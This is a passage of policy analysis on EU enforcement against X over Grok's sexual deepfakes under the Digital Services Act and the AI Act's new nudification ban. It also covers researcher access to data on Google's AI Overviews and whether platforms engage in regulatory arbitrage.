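On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), names two duties that X may have breached. The first is the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, here from illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. The second is the duty to send the Commission a separate risk assessment before launching a feature with a critical effect on the platform's risks. The Commission also widened an older investigation into how X recommends posts. MediaLaws' *The Commission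 Moves on Grok* connects the two investigations because X had also brought Grok into its recommender systems, so the same model could create a harmful image and help decide who saw it.

X's own risk reports may be the most important evidence. X has published three annual reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. She examined the legal and technical links between X and the three versions of Grok that the group offers, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" under Article 34. In either case, X should have assessed it. The treatment of ChatGPT's conversations also depends on the phrase "related system", so a decision against X could define it for OpenAI too. The link is closer for Grok, though, because Grok posted its images on the platform, whereas a private ChatGPT conversation reaches only the user.

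Vergnolle also criticises how the reports covered the protection of minors, which they treated mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting minors' access. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". This approach addresses children's access to the platform but not the use of a tool to make abusive images of children who have never used it.

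The Commission had reached no public decision on Grok by early December 2026. Its list of actions showed no preliminary findings in July, and Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the investigation as still open. The Commission accepted an action plan from X in July, but that plan followed an earlier fine (*EU-Verfahren*, 2026) and was not a remedy for Grok.

Ten months is not unusually long for the Commission, as the three DSA cases that had ended in fines by July show.

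| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, earlier case | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million, December 2025 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million, July 2026 |
| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, May 2026 |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | None by late July 2026 | None |

The fines took between 19 and 28 months. At that pace, a fine over Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028. Vergnolle points to heavy American pressure on the EU to scale back DSA enforcement, but the timing alone is not yet evidence that the pressure has worked.

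### What the AI Act added after Grok

In January 2026, the AI Act contained no specific ban on tools that make sexual deepfakes. The new ban took effect on 2 December, so it covers what Grok does now but not what it did at the start of the year. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that when a general chatbot lacks adequate safeguards, the ban prohibits the part of the system that makes the images.

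Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the ones it had. This objection is strong for Grok on X, since the DSA already required X to assess and reduce exactly this risk. It is weaker for the same model offered elsewhere, because the ban also covers services outside the DSA's risk duties, such as an independent image app with 2 million users or a standalone Grok app that no one had designated. Compliance with the ban is also simpler to check. The Commission can test whether a user can still get the images, whereas under the DSA it has to show that X's assessment or its safeguards were inadequate for a very large platform.

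The ban also treats modified models more strictly than the one-third rule does. According to Köver, anyone who strips the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the result as a new system of their own, regardless of how much compute they used.

National market authorities will supervise the EU ban on AI nudification apps in most cases, but the AI Office supervises AI systems in designated platforms, including Grok. Köver writes that the national authorities, not the Commission, will supervise the ban and that the AI Office will coordinate, which omits the AI Office's supervision of Grok. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* names both the national authorities and the AI Office as enforcers and announces draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

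On the day the ban began, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep people from finding nudification apps. The DSA's top-tier duties don't cover the many small apps that never reach 45 million users. One way to deal with these apps is to apply the duties to the few designated services through which people find them.

### A data request about Google's AI Overviews

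Outside researchers have begun to test another part of the DSA, Article 40(4), on AI in search. AlgorithmWatch's study of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, relies on this provision. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers' work under Article 40(4) must help detect systemic risks or assess a company's measures against them. A study of lost traffic to news sites fits this requirement well because it concerns media pluralism.

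Researchers could use the public data available under Article 40(12) to collect the summaries and see which sites Google cites. They couldn't find out whether people who saw a summary were less likely to click on a link, because only Google has that record. AlgorithmWatch's request therefore tests the vetted route. Outsiders could measure an effect of AI answers that no company report has shown if Google supplies click data for comparable searches with and without a summary. They could not use totals alone to separate the effect of the summaries from other reasons for falling traffic.

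Researchers have no such right for a chatbot outside the designated services. They could study Google's model in Search this way but not in a separate, undesignated app, even if both gave the same answer. The Commission has another source of information because it is also investigating whether Google's use of AI Overviews breaks competition law, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*.

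### What these records can show about motive

The best-documented cases are evidence against the prediction that developers choose the form with the fewest duties. Google put AI answers into Search, Microsoft put them into Bing and X put Grok into its social network, and each feature came under the DSA's heaviest duties. A company that cared mainly about avoiding those duties would have kept the AI in a separate app, so these companies evidently cared more about the reach of their existing services.

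X's omission of Grok from its risk reports isn't arbitrage in the sense of the four tests, because X didn't change the form of the product. If Vergnolle is right about Article 34, X failed to do what the law required. The reports don't show why. Someone at X may have decided that Grok belonged to another company and lay outside the DSA, may have wanted to avoid recording a known danger, or may never have considered including Grok. Vergnolle cites press accounts of internal documents saying that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which makes neglect plausible. She herself blames speed, edginess and market value, and links to a report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of having encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. That suspicion is unproven, but it would be a motive unrelated to saving on compliance.

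Researchers could test for arbitrage as Acharya and colleagues did with banks, by checking whether the companies with the most to gain behave differently. Signs of arbitrage around user thresholds would be several chatbots with counts just under 45 million, or a developer that made its chatbot search less often as its count approached that figure. There are too few published AI figures for this test, and none is close to the threshold. Companies that publish no figure, such as Anthropic, can't be included.

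Internal documents could answer more questions. For a developer near the threshold, the useful documents would be experiments on how often the chatbot should search and any estimate of what a designation would cost. If the developer made the chatbot search less often after seeing that estimate, and against its product team's advice, the case for arbitrage would be strong. For X, drafts of its risk reports would show whether anyone had proposed including Grok and, if so, who removed it.

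Regulators can obtain such documents. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* notes that the Commission can seize documents and question witnesses under the DSA. In the United States, the FTC has subpoenaed two developers. Munene's *EU Orders X to Preserve Grok AI Records Through 2026* reports that the Commission has also ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until 31 December 2026. The investigation will probably last longer than that, so the Commission will have to extend the order or collect what it needs by then.
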